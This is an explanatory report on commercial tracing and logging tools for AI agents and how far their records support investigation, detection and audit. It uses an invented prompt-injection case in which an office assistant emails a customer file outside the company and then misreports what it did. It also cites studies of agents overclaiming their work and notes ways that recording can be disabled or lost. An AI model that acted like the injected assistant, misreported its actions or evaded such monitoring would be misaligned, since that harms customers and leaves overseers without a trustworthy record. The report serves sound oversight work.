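# Commercial logging and tracing tools for AI agents, and how far their records serve safety

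## How an agent's actions become a trace

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write code, process refunds and handle email, and many track them with observability products, which collect, store and display records of what a running system did. Engineers buy these products to find faults, control costs and check quality. If an agent causes harm, the same records may be the main evidence available.

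### The loop and the final answer

Each turn of the loop begins when the software around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with an answer or a request to call a tool, such as one that opens a file. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI as a model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts and state.

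The user normally reads only the agent's last reply, which leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls, or about 65 per session among those with any. The agent's closing report referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so the low share is not a problem in itself. But it was much the same whether or not a human later had to correct the work, so a report that mentions few actions does not warn the user of trouble.

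False reports are a bigger problem than short ones. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, where a file counted as opened if even one distinctive line of it reached the model. In 80.4% of these runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The researchers could establish this only because they could compare the reports with the tool calls. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which the agent performed the action it reports but claims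 a broader outcome than the action established.

Checking the result instead of the report does not solve the problem either. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those runs. The most common failure, in 164 runs, was a missing permission, usually the patient's consent.

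### Spans, traces and the path to storage

Most of the vocabulary for recording an agent's steps comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and sending traces, metrics and logs, which more than 90 vendors support. A trace is the linked record of everything done to serve one request. It consists of spans, which are timed steps such as a model call or a tool call. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier, the identifier shared by the whole trace, and the identifier of its parent, the larger step it belongs to. The parent identifiers arrange the spans in a tree, and the span with no parent is the root. Attributes are named fields on a span, such as the model's name or the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

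Instrumentation, the code inside the agent or its framework that produces the spans, is often a few lines that wrap the function calling the model. An exporter then sends the spans to storage, either directly or through an intermediate program called a collector. OpenTelemetry's *Collector* lists retries, batching, encryption and the filtering of sensitive data among a collector's jobs, so a trace can lose data before it is stored. The storage backend consists of a database and the screens on which engineers search and read traces. If the agent calls a program on another machine, the call has to include the trace identifier. Otherwise that machine's spans end up in a separate trace, or in none.

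The design predates language models and comes from web services. A single Google search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw that it was slow might not know which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the tracing system Google built for this problem, which already used trees of spans with parent identifiers. Dapper kept only a fraction of traces, because one request in thousands was enough for many purposes. To protect private data, it stored the names of calls without their contents, unless a developer chose to add some. Both choices work for diagnosing a slow service, because the slowness appears in many requests. But an agent may leak a customer's file only once, and a reviewer would then need the contents of that one request.

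### An office assistant sends out a customer file

We use one invented example throughout. An employee asks an AI office assistant to handle the morning's unread email. One message looks like a supplier's query but also contains a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads that changes what the agent does. The hidden text directs the assistant to find a certain customer's file and send it to an outside address. The assistant does so, then tells the employee: "You had one new message, a supplier's query. I've dealt with it."

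The case is plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company Aim Security had found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker reach sensitive data just by sending the user an email. In December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three more ways to attack the same product.

The assistant's trace might look like this, with times in seconds from the start of the request:

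```
ID  Parent  Step                             Time        Attributes
A   none    invoke_agent office-assistant    0.0–12.4    conversation: conv_31
B   A       ├─ chat model-m                  0.0–2.1     tokens in 1,850, out 60
C   A       ├─ execute_tool read_email       2.1–2.6     tool: read_email
D   A       ├─ chat model-m                  2.6–5.0     tokens in 2,610, out 75
E   A       ├─ execute_tool open_file        5.0–5.3     tool: open_file
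F   A       ├─ chat model-m                  5.3–8.9     tokens in 8,885, out 110
G   A       ├─ execute_tool send_email       8.9–9.7     tool: send_email
H   A       └─ chat model-m                  9.7–12.4    tokens in 9,010, out 95
```

The step names follow OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions, which are agreed names for model and agent activity. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists them.

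An engineer can learn from these eight lines that the assistant opened a file and sent an email, neither of which its reply mentioned. The model's input grew by more than 6,000 tokens between spans D and F, so something long entered the conversation at span E. But the lines do not give the file's name, the recipient's address or the text of the supplier's message. Those would be further attributes, which the deployer (the organisation running the agent) may or may not store.

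The tree also doesn't show how one step influenced another, and adding attributes would not fix this. Spans B to H all have the same parent, A. Their order shows that the assistant read the email before it opened the file, but no link connects the two steps. In Google's search system, a parent link usually meant that one program had called another. In the assistant, span C influenced span D through the text of the conversation, so an investigator has to infer that influence by reading the text.

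The trace would not raise an alarm by itself either. OpenTelemetry gives each span a status, and the default value means the step finished without an error. All eight spans here would have it. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two similar examples. A medical scheduling agent cancels an appointment before securing a new one, against the patient's instructions, and every tool call returns a success code. A reimbursement agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it, and every span completes normally. In each case the fault is in what the steps mean, so a check for errors or delays will miss it.

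### Recording inside the agent and at its boundary

Instrumentation inside the agent's code can record the whole conversation: the employee's request, the supplier's email, the model's replies and whatever the tools returned. It can't follow an action once a tool starts other programs. Suppose the hidden text had told the assistant to run a script instead of calling the email tool. The trace would contain one successful tool call, but not the files the script opened or the server it contacted. Zheng and colleagues make this criticism of application-level tracing in general, and list Langfuse, LangSmith and Datadog among the industry tools affected. They add that such tracing relies on the agent's cooperation, since a single shell command can escape it.

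The alternative is boundary recording, done by a gateway, a tool server or the operating system. A gateway that handles the assistant's email would capture the recipient and the attachment even if a developer had left out the instrumentation. An operating-system monitor would capture the script's file access and network connections. Such records usually lack the reason for an action. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same to a system monitor as a hijacked agent writing malicious code. A boundary record may also fail to show which agent or which user's task led to a call, particularly where several agents share an account.

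AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, tries to join the two views from outside the agent. It captures the text passing between agent and model where the machine encrypts and decrypts it, and records program launches, file access and network connections from the operating system's kernel. It then matches the streams by which process started which, how close together events occurred, and whether a filename or command in the model's reply appears in a later system event. In one test, the team told a coding agent to build a project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read a system file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model read those and judged the behaviour inconsistent with the task. The monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. The team devised this single attack themselves and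 give no false-alarm rate, so the test shows that the two kinds of record can be joined but provides little evidence of how reliably this works.

*AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, takes a similar approach by attaching process events, file changes and network traffic to each tool call. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging methods work from inside the agent, fewer work at a boundary, and only a few combine the two, as AgentCanary does.

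### Traces and audit logs

An engineer debugging a fault wants enough traces to explain it soon after it appears, so it hardly matters if the product kept one trace in ten, left out the message text or deletes everything after a month. An audit log records who did what, and under which authority, as evidence. It needs to include every action of the kind it covers and have some protection against later changes, because its reader may have reason to doubt the company that kept it.

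Span G shows that the email tool ran at 8.9 seconds. An audit entry for the same event would also record whose account the assistant used and whether anyone had permitted it to send customer files outside the company. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but much less often include information about permissions.

An audit log also has to preserve mistakes that were later corrected. Wang, Pei and colleagues had agents handle tasks such as order updates, and planted an error in many of the runs, such as choosing the wrong order. Letting the agent repair its work at the end raised the share of correct final results from 25% to 99%. The share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because the agent had already altered the wrong order before it made the repair.

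The two kinds of record can overlap. Sigelman and colleagues report that Google's engineers began using Dapper to check whether programs applied the required authentication and encryption, a use its designers had not foreseen. This worked because the traces happened to contain the details the engineers needed.

### The products and their buyers

Developers who build agents are the main customers for specialist tracing tools such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix. Many of these tools also let developers compare prompts, assemble test sets and score replies.

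General monitoring suites come from companies that already monitor servers and websites, and the buyers are often operations teams that use the same suites for everything else. Datadog's *Agent Observability* advertises fault-finding, cost control and quality checks, as well as detecting prompt injections and removing sensitive data. Datadog charges by the number of model calls, so the office assistant's request would count as four. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) argues for buying such a product. It says that monitoring warns of failures a team has predicted, whereas observability lets the team investigate failures it has not predicted. Its examples are a wrong answer, a search that retrieves the wrong document and a prompt change that triples spending on tokens.

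Cloud companies and model providers have consoles that show activity on their own platforms. A customer that already runs its agents there gets some record with little extra work, though steps the agents take elsewhere may be missing. Tool gateways sit between agents and the tools they call. Security and platform teams buy them to control which agent may use which tool, and the gateways also record the calls.

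There is demand for fuller records. Wang, Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, and 21% had mature governance for them. Deloitte listed audit trails that record the full sequence of an agent's actions as one of the essentials.

### Three uses for the record

If the customer discovers that its file has leaked, an investigator has to work back from the leak to span G, and from there to the email that the assistant read at span C. To support an investigation, the record must let someone reconstruct what the agent did and what led it to do so.

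Detecting misuse is harder in one respect, because nobody has complained yet. On an ordinary day the assistant may open hundreds of files and send hundreds of emails for good reasons. To help with detection, the record must contain something that sets this trace apart, and it must reach a person or program in time to prevent this leak, or at least the next one.

An auditor may have no particular incident in mind, but wants to know who authorised the assistant to handle customer files, what rules applied and whether the assistant kept to them over a whole year. The record serves an audit only if someone outside the company can use it to check those things without taking the company's word that it is complete and unaltered.

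## What the shared standard and the main products record

Whether a real trace would identify both the file that the office assistant sent and the recipient depends on what developers should record under the GenAI conventions and on what each product's connection to the agent sends.

### Operations and fields in the GenAI conventions

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its companion document on agents name eight operations. Three appear in the assistant's trace: `invoke_agent` for a whole run of the agent, `chat` for a call to the model, and `execute_tool` for a call to a tool. Of the rest, `create_agent` is for setting up an agent, usually on a remote service, `retrieval` is for searching a document store, and the remaining three are for other kinds of request to a model.

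Every field has a requirement level. Instrumentation must always fill in required fields, and must fill in conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds, for example when the value is available. It should normally fill in recommended fields. Opt-in fields stay empty until a developer switches them on. The main fields divide up like this:

| Level | Model call | Tool call |
| --- | --- | --- |
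| Required | Operation, provider | Operation |
| Conditionally required | Model requested, conversation ID, type of error | Type of error |
| Recommended | Model that replied, tokens in and out, reason the model stopped, settings such as temperature | Tool's name, type and description, call ID |
| Opt-in | Standing instructions, messages sent to the model, messages it returned, definitions of the available tools | Arguments passed to the tool, result it returned |

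The first three rows give an engineer most of what is needed to find slow, costly or failing calls, but an investigator mostly needs the last row. For a tool call that succeeds, the conventions require only the operation field, and its value is always `execute_tool`. Even the tool's name is only recommended, although the span's title should also include it.

The record of which model acted is also less reliable than it looks. Many companies offer other firms' models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so the value in the required provider field is inferred by the instrumentation, and OpenTelemetry warns that it may be wrong. The model requested can also differ from the model that replied. An investigator trying to find out which model decided to send the customer's file would want the name of the model that replied and the server's address, but the standard only recommends recording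 them.

Agent spans have fields for the agent's name, identifier and version. A reviewer could tell from the version number that the assistant changed between Monday and Tuesday. But recording the standing instructions is opt-in, so the reviewer might need a copy of them from elsewhere to see what changed.

When an agent searches a document store, recording the query text and the list of documents found is opt-in. Each listed document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so if someone edits a document after the agent has read it, an investigator who looks up the identifier will find the new text.

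### Why message text is off by default

OpenTelemetry leaves out messages and instructions unless a developer asks for them, on the grounds that the text is often sensitive and there is a lot of it. Companies may also have to follow privacy rules, or want customers' data and operational data to be open to different people.

The privacy reason is serious because a full trace of the office assistant's morning would put a second copy of the customer's file into the tracing database, where engineers with no legitimate reason to read it could find it. An attacker who broke into that database would get the contents of every file the assistant had opened.

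The records are also large, because every call to the model resends the conversation so far. The assistant's four model calls took in a total of 22,355 tokens, although the finished conversation was only about 9,100 tokens long. The supplier's email would appear four times, once as the email tool's result and once in the input of each later model call.

Storing the input of every model call takes much more space in longer sessions. If each turn adds a similar amount of text, the inputs of *n* model calls together take up (*n* + 1)/2 times as much space as the last input alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found an average of about 65 tool calls per coding session. At one tool call per turn, a session of that length would have 66 model calls, and storing every input would take more than 33 times the space of storing only the last.

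A deployer could therefore save most of the cost by keeping only the messages of the last model call, which include all the earlier ones. This fails if the agent's framework cuts or summarises earlier turns to make room, because the last call then contains only the shortened version.

The conventions describe three ways to handle the text. The default is to record none of it. Developers can also put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best for testing before release, or for cases where the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. For agents in real use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference on the span, so that a company can restrict who reads the text without hiding the timings.

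Separate storage is probably the best of the three for investigators, since it makes keeping the text easier to justify. But the reference is useless if someone deletes the stored text or refuses access to it. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's conventions marked a common way to write the references as still to do. The conventions also let instrumentation filter or shorten messages, so an investigator can't assume that a message on a span is complete.

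### A draft standard with two versions in use

In April 2026, OpenTelemetry still marked every field specific to generative AI as "Development", its label for definitions that may change. The conventions that define these fields have since gained their own repository. Anthropic linked to it in October when it announced that its traces follow the conventions.

OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing instrumentation to keep producing the older format (version 1.36 or earlier) by default and to offer the newer one as a setting, so that customers' dashboards don't break. As a result, both formats are in use at once. Coralogix, a monitoring company, documents that the OpenLLMetry project's add-on for Anthropic's models writes the provider's name in a field called `gen_ai.system`, where the current conventions require `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search on the current field name would miss all of the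 add-on's spans.

The same add-on uses its own switch for capturing message text instead of the standard one. A deployer who relies on the standard switch could store text it meant to leave out or lose text it meant to keep. These mistakes might not trigger an error, so the deployer may not notice until someone inspects a trace.

Message text can also be lost when a product accepts only some kinds of data. Docker, whose software can run agents, notes that Langfuse and LangSmith accept traces but reject logs and metrics. The GenAI conventions allow instrumentation to put message text in log entries, because some programming languages can't yet attach structured data to a span. If instrumentation puts the text only there, neither product will receive it.

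Some vendors reconcile the differences themselves. Langfuse's *LLM Observability via OpenTelemetry* explains that the product translates incoming fields into its own format because the conventions are still changing. This helps an engineer who works in one product, but an auditor who compares records from two products, or from the beginning and end of one year, may have to work out which fields correspond.

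### The office assistant with the fewest and the most fields

With only the required fields, and the conditionally required ones whose conditions hold, the assistant's trace would look like this:

```
ID  Parent  Time       Fields
A   none    0.0–12.4   invoke_agent, provider-p, model-m, office-assistant, conv_31
B   A       0.0–2.1    chat, provider-p, model-m, conv_31
C   A       2.1–2.6    execute_tool
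D   A       2.6–5.0    chat, provider-p, model-m, conv_31
E   A       5.0–5.3    execute_tool
F   A       5.3–8.9    chat, provider-p, model-m, conv_31
G   A       8.9–9.7    execute_tool
H   A       9.7–12.4   chat, provider-p, model-m, conv_31
```

An engineer can see that the assistant ran for 12.4 seconds, called the model four times, used three tools and had no errors, but not which tools it used. The tool names and token counts in the previous section's fuller trace come from recommended fields.

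If the deployer switches on every optional field, the same spans also contain the text. The most useful additions are these:

```
ID  Field                        Value
A   gen_ai.system_instructions   Help staff with email. Use the tools provided.
A   gen_ai.input.messages        Please handle this morning's unread email.
C   gen_ai.tool.call.result      [supplier's email, including the hidden text]
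E   gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   file: customers/hartley.pdf
E   gen_ai.tool.call.result      [full text of the file]
G   gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   to: orders@supplier.example, attach: hartley.pdf
G   gen_ai.tool.call.result      accepted for delivery
H   gen_ai.output.messages       You had one new message, a supplier's query...
```

An investigator could now reconstruct the leak in a few minutes. The hidden text at span C contains a request for the customer's file, the assistant opens that file at span E, and at span G it sends the file to the address given in the hidden text.

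Some of this information appears twice. The model's reply at span F contains its request to send the email, and span G contains the arguments that the tool received. If the two differ, the software between the model and the tool changed the request, so the fault may not lie with the model.

The fields answer an investigator's questions unevenly:

| Question | Required fields only | Every optional field |
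| --- | --- | --- |
| When did the assistant run, and did any step fail? | Yes | Yes |
| Which tools did it use? | Only if the span titles name them | Yes |
| Which file did it send, and to whom? | No | Yes |
| What had it read before it sent the file? | No | Yes |
| Which employee made the request? | No | No |
| Whose account sent the email? | No | No |
| Did anyone approve the email? | No | No |
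| Did the assistant save anything to memory? | No | Only if it used a tool to do so |

As of April 2026, the OpenTelemetry conventions defined no field on agent spans for the items in the last four rows: the user, the credential (the account or key that gives an agent access to a system), a human approval, or a change to the agent's memory. Switching on every option doesn't add these fields. The text may mention the items, for instance if the employee signed the request, but this isn't reliable.

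Timings sometimes give indirect evidence of whether a person approved an action. Span G starts when span F ends, which leaves no time for a person to read the email and approve it. A 30-second gap would be harder to interpret, because a careful manager or a busy server could have caused it.

Memory matters because an injected instruction can take effect well after the assistant reads it. Suppose the hidden text had told the assistant to remember that all invoices should also go to the outside address. The assistant might save that note on Monday and send the first invoice on Thursday, in a separate trace. An investigator who starts from Thursday's trace would see the assistant act on the note and would have to find out where it came from. Monday's trace would show an ordinary tool span if the assistant had saved the note through a tool, but it might have no span for the save if the framework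 had done it automatically.

Messages between agents are recorded a little better. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's run gets its own `invoke_agent` span, whose opt-in message fields can hold the first agent's message.

Deployers can also add their own fields, such as an employee number or the name of the person who approved an action. An auditor would then depend on each deployer having added such fields before the incident, and would find different field names at every company.

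### What the products send and receive

Langfuse, LangSmith, Datadog and similar products can store only the data sent to them, so the same product may hold full conversations for one customer and only timings for another. The contents of the records often depend more on how the agent is connected to the product than on which product the customer uses.

Anthropic's trace export for its Claude models, for example, feeds many of these products. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced the export as a public beta on October 14. The export covers three ways of building on Claude: direct requests to the model, Managed Agents (which Anthropic hosts), and the company's SDKs (packages of ready-made code for calling the model). The announcement lists Arize, Datadog, Langfuse, LangSmith and seven others among the tools that can receive the traces, and names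 Databricks as a place to track token usage by team. Daws's *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (2026) reported another destination in November.

An administrator can switch the export on by setting up API tracing in Anthropic's console, and Anthropic's servers then produce the spans. A developer can also use SDK tracing, which produces the spans in the customer's own program. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) explains how the coverage of the two methods differs. API tracing covers any program that calls the model and records tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, but misses tools that run on the customer's side. SDK tracing records the customer's tools if Anthropic's tool runner executes them, but misses web search. A customer that uses both gets all the spans in one trace. Customers that reach Claude through Amazon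 Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can use only SDK tracing.

Suppose the office assistant runs on Claude and its email and file tools run on the deployer's own computers. API tracing alone would record the four model calls (spans B, D, F and H) but no tool spans, so it would miss the moment the email was sent.

The default setting for API tracing is "Metadata only", which leaves out prompts and replies. Digital Matters advises web agencies to keep this setting until their clients agree in writing to send the text to an observability vendor. If a customer switches to "Full content", the assistant's tool requests and their results should appear in the messages of the model calls, even without tool spans. An investigator could then see that the model had asked to send the file, but would have only indirect evidence that the email tool had run, namely the result that the deployer's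 software reported to the model.

Anthropic presents the export partly as a safety measure. It advises customers to give an agent little access at first: "Review its traces, then widen its access as it proves reliable." The default setting doesn't support this sensible advice well. A manager who reviewed only the office assistant's metadata from the morning of the leak would probably find nothing wrong, and might well give it more access.

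The provider can hold fuller records than the customer exports. Anthropic's *セッショントレーシング*, a guide to session tracing for Managed Agents, describes a console view that shows the content of each event and the details of each tool call and its result. Only developers and administrators can open this view, though a program can also fetch the underlying events. A customer that exported only metadata might still find the text in the provider's records.

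Anthropic's add-in for Microsoft Office comes closest to the invented assistant. According to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*, customers can send a full audit trail from Claude in Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook to a collector they run themselves. The trail includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* adds that every user turn produces its own tree of spans. A deployer that had set this up could probably have identified the leaked file and its recipient on the same day. Enterprise customers and organisations that connect through a cloud provider or a gateway can use this option, but they have to configure it before the incident.

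What a product records from the coding agent Claude Code depends on how it connects to the agent. Claude Code's built-in tracing, which Anthropic leaves off by default, can send spans to other companies' products. Fiddler, which sells one of them, reports that these spans include the user's prompts and the agent's permission decisions, but lack the model's replies and the inputs and outputs of tools. Langfuse connects through hooks instead (points where Claude Code lets outside code run) and captures prompts, replies and tool use. An investigator who wanted both the permission decisions and the replies might need both connections.

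Anthropic says the standard export from its Agent SDK shows which tools an agent called, how long model requests took, how many tokens they used and where failures occurred. Langfuse's integration for the same SDK records every step with its inputs and outputs, and its instructions don't tell users to turn on content capture separately. The default in the OpenTelemetry conventions is therefore a poor guide to what a given product stores. Some vendors collect the text by default because their customers want to read it when they debug.

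Connections can also miss whole agents. LangChain's *Trace Claude Managed Agents* describes a wrapper that sends sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents to LangChain's product LangSmith. The wrapper works only in the programming language TypeScript. It records agent creation, session events and the flow of messages, but not subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work. If the office assistant had passed the supplier's email to a subagent, and the subagent had sent the file, the LangSmith trace would contain at most the delegation. LangChain says full tracing would need access to a separate stream of events.

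Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for customer-service and sales agents. Its *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an export of whole sessions, including turns, messages, model calls, actions, quality scores and feedback. If a customer complained during the session in which something went wrong, the feedback could help an investigator find the right trace.

OpenAI's Agents API, through which customers run agents on OpenAI's platform, also exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format once an organisation has enabled this. OpenAI builds each trace after the turn ends, so the agent's answer may appear before the trace does. The delay makes no difference to an investigation the next day, but a program that monitored only finished traces would detect the customer's file only after it had gone. OpenAI provides a separate stream of live events that shows progress while the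 agent is working.

The table below compares the connections whose contents the vendors or their partners spell out.

| Product and connection | Messages | Tool activity | Other contents and gaps | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Platform, API tracing | Off by default | Tools on Anthropic's servers only | Works with any program that calls the model | Digital Matters |
| Claude for Microsoft 365, customer's collector | Prompts | Inputs and outputs | References to documents | Anthropic |
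| Claude Code, built-in tracing | Prompts, no replies | Calls without inputs or outputs | Permission decisions | Fiddler |
| Langfuse, Agent SDK integration | Yes | Inputs and outputs | Performance figures | Langfuse |
| LangSmith, Managed Agents wrapper | Yes | Top-level session events | No subagents | LangChain |
| Salesforce Agentforce, session export | Yes | Actions | Quality scores and feedback | Salesforce |

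Among these, only Claude Code's tracing is described as recording permission decisions. Those records help auditors examine what the agent was allowed to do as well as what it did.

Whether a trace identifies the user tends to depend on the developer. Agnost, an analytics company that accepts traces from LangSmith's software, tells developers to pass a user ID and a session ID with each call. If a developer forgets the user ID, an otherwise complete trace may not show who made the request.

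Model providers may hold identity information in other records. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe two features added in October 2026. Customers can now break down token use and costs by the user or service account behind each request. They can also tell Anthropic which of their own end customers a request is for, so that Anthropic can restrict one abusive customer without cutting off the whole organisation. Both features could help an investigator narrow down who was using an agent, but they serve billing and enforcement, and the investigator would still have to match their records to the right trace.

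### Customers' access to reasoning text

Many models write intermediate text, called reasoning text, before they answer or act. This part of the record is the most likely to contain an explanation of why the assistant opened the customer's file. A company using the model can store this text only if the model provider sends it, because no observability product can record text that stays on the provider's servers.

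The GenAI conventions had no separate field for reasoning text in April 2026, so it would have to be recorded as part of the model's output messages, which are opt-in. Some products do collect it. Langfuse, for example, lists Claude's reasoning among the data its Claude Code connection tracks, although it can store only as much of the reasoning as Claude Code receives.

If the provider returns the full text, a customer can keep it like any other message. At span D, the assistant might have written that it should open the customer's file because the supplier's email asked for it. An investigator could then trace the leak directly to the injected instruction.

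A summary is less dependable because it might describe the same step as "gathering the documents needed to answer the supplier", which is accurate in a way but omits the one detail that matters. The customer doesn't have the original, so it can't tell whether the model failed to detect something odd or the summary left it out.

Some providers return the model's reasoning as an encrypted block that only they can decrypt. The customer's software can store the block and send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. An investigator can tell from the trace that reasoning text existed but cannot read it. They would have to ask the provider to decrypt the block, and the provider might refuse or no longer hold the key.

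When the provider returns none of the model's reasoning but counts it as output, a customer can still estimate its length by comparing the output token count with the length of the visible reply. If span F had used 2,000 output tokens to produce a short request to the email tool, most of them would have been hidden reasoning. That would suggest the model had deliberated at length before sending the file, but it would not show what the model had considered.

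A customer can still record what the agent did. The arguments to the email tool identify the file and the recipient even when the reasoning is unavailable. Tool inputs and results are therefore the better place to start for a deployer that has to choose what to store, particularly as reasoning text may not accurately explain why a model acted.

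## What is lost before and after a trace is stored

The office assistant emails the customer's file in less than a second, but an investigator may not look for a record of it for weeks. For the recipient's address to still be available then, the agent's software has to record it in a span, an exporter has to deliver the span, a sampling rule has to keep it, and the storage has to retain it. A deployer that has switched on every opt-in field can still lose the address at any of these steps.

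### What Claude Code leaves out

Claude Code is a good case because Anthropic documents the gaps in its records in unusual detail. Tracing is off by default, and no spans leave the machine until someone turns on two settings and chooses a destination. Each prompt then produces a trace of the model calls and tool calls that follow, including those of subagents. Each tool call has separate spans for the time it waited for permission and the time it ran.

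The trace still contains almost no text. Claude Code redacts prompts, tool details (such as file paths) and tool content (such as the output of a command) until an administrator turns on a separate setting for each. By default, the event for a prompt gives only its length. With tool details on, a span includes some of a tool's arguments, but unless a debugging mode is also on, the fuller set goes into separate log events. Langfuse and LangSmith reject logs, so a deployer that relied on either product alone would lose some of the detail it had chosen to record.

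Size limits also remove content. Claude Code truncates most captured content at 60 KB and records the original length. In log events, it truncates each tool argument at 512 characters and the full set of arguments at about 4,000, but it sends shell commands in full.

Anthropic's add-in for Microsoft Office, which is closer to our invented assistant, has a tighter limit and by default cuts each prompt, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters. The customer's file was about 6,300 tokens, or around 25,000 characters at roughly four per token, so the record would keep about a sixth of it. That hardly matters if the file's name survives, because an investigator can open the original. The supplier's email is a bigger concern. It would fit at around 3,000 characters, but an attacker could push the hidden instructions past the cutoff by putting a page of ordinary text before them.

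Administrators can raise the add-in's limit to 32,000 characters. Anthropic tells them to check their storage first, because many products shorten or drop oversized fields. A deployer that loses a whole span keeps less data than it would have with the lower limit.

Some tool results leave no output event even with tool content switched on. Claude Code records a tool's output only when the call succeeds. If a command prints a list of passwords and then fails, a separate log event records the type of error, and the error message if tool details are on, but an investigator might not learn what the command printed. The file-reading tool also leaves no output event when it returns an image or a PDF, such as the customer's file in our example.

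A deployer can recover much of this by storing the raw requests to the model and its responses, since each request repeats the conversation so far. Claude Code can write these to files without shortening them, but it always removes the model's reasoning text first, regardless of settings.

In its ordinary setups, the Office add-in leaves out the model's replies, the questions the model asks the user, and the user's answers. An investigator could see that the assistant had sent the file, but not that it then told the employee only about a supplier's query. When a tool call starts, the add-in records whether the call requires the user's approval, but it doesn't record the user's decision. A refusal usually appears as a failed call. But if the user declines a change to the assistant's saved instructions, the span still counts as a success, and only the tool's output shows that the user declined.

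### Who can turn the recording off

Developers run Claude Code on their own machines, so an administrator who wants a reliable record has to stop them from changing the settings. Claude Code supports this with managed settings, which override a developer's own. If the managed settings include the address of the company's collector, Claude Code removes any competing address when it starts. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could still redirect one kind of record while the rest went to the company.

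Even if an administrator locks the address that records are sent to, a developer can disable the traces or log events, or print them to the screen instead, unless the administrator has locked that setting too. A project's configuration file can also turn a signal off if nobody has set that control elsewhere, so an attacker who hides instructions in a shared project could add a line that stops the log. Anthropic doesn't let a downloaded project turn recording on, capture text or choose a destination, which protects developers from a project that tries to copy their work to a stranger's server.

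An update can change what is recorded even if no one changes the settings. For a few versions, Claude Code sent a "safety event" with details of the check that blocked an action, such as a company rule or an automatic classifier. Anthropic withdrew this event in version 2.1.312. The remaining events show that Claude Code refused a call, but not always which check refused it.

Anthropic has also added a safeguard for shell commands, where an agent's trace usually ends. When tracing is on, Claude Code gives each command the current trace's identifier, and a program that reads it can add its own spans to the trace. The program needs its own export settings, because Claude Code doesn't pass those on. This helps trace a company's own scripts, but a malicious script would ignore the identifier. If the agent reaches the model through a custom proxy, Claude Code doesn't pass the identifier unless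 the deployer turns that setting back on.

### Records that never arrive

Delivery can fail without anyone noticing. If an administrator enters a faulty collector address for the Office add-in, for example by leaving out `https://`, the add-in stops sending traces and logs. The only sign on the user's machine is one warning in the browser's console, which few people open, so the deployer might not discover the mistake until it needs the records. Claude Code can also stop sending records if the script that supplies its login details for the collector breaks. Anthropic advises administrators to submit a prompt after setup and check that the event arrives. Repeating that test every day would catch most of these failures quickly.

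Storage products also reject data when they receive too much of it. LangSmith rejects anything over the limits listed in LangChain's *Usage and billing*: hourly limits on the number of events and the amount of data, a monthly limit that administrators can set, and a cap of 25,000 runs (LangSmith's word for spans) per trace. LangChain's own software retries after a rejection, but the company warns that retries will run out if the overload continues.

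*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at Algen.AI, describes the company's governance product of the same name. By default, the product allows at most ten levels of nested spans so that a recursive fault can't use up the machine's memory.

An ordinary coding session, with about 65 tool calls, stays far below the limits of 25,000 spans and ten levels. An agent that gets stuck in a loop or keeps starting subagents might reach them. The limits therefore take effect mainly when an agent behaves abnormally, which is when an investigator would most want the spans.

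### New interfaces that tracing libraries miss

A tracing library that wraps the functions for calling a model covers only the functions its developers knew about. When a model provider adds new functions, calls to them leave no spans, but the agent works normally and no error appears.

Anthropic opened Managed Agents to the public in April 2026. Braintrust, which sells an observability product, had a Python library that wrapped Claude's message functions but not the new functions for agents and sessions. If a developer had moved an agent to the new interface, the agent would have worked as before, but its traces would have stopped.

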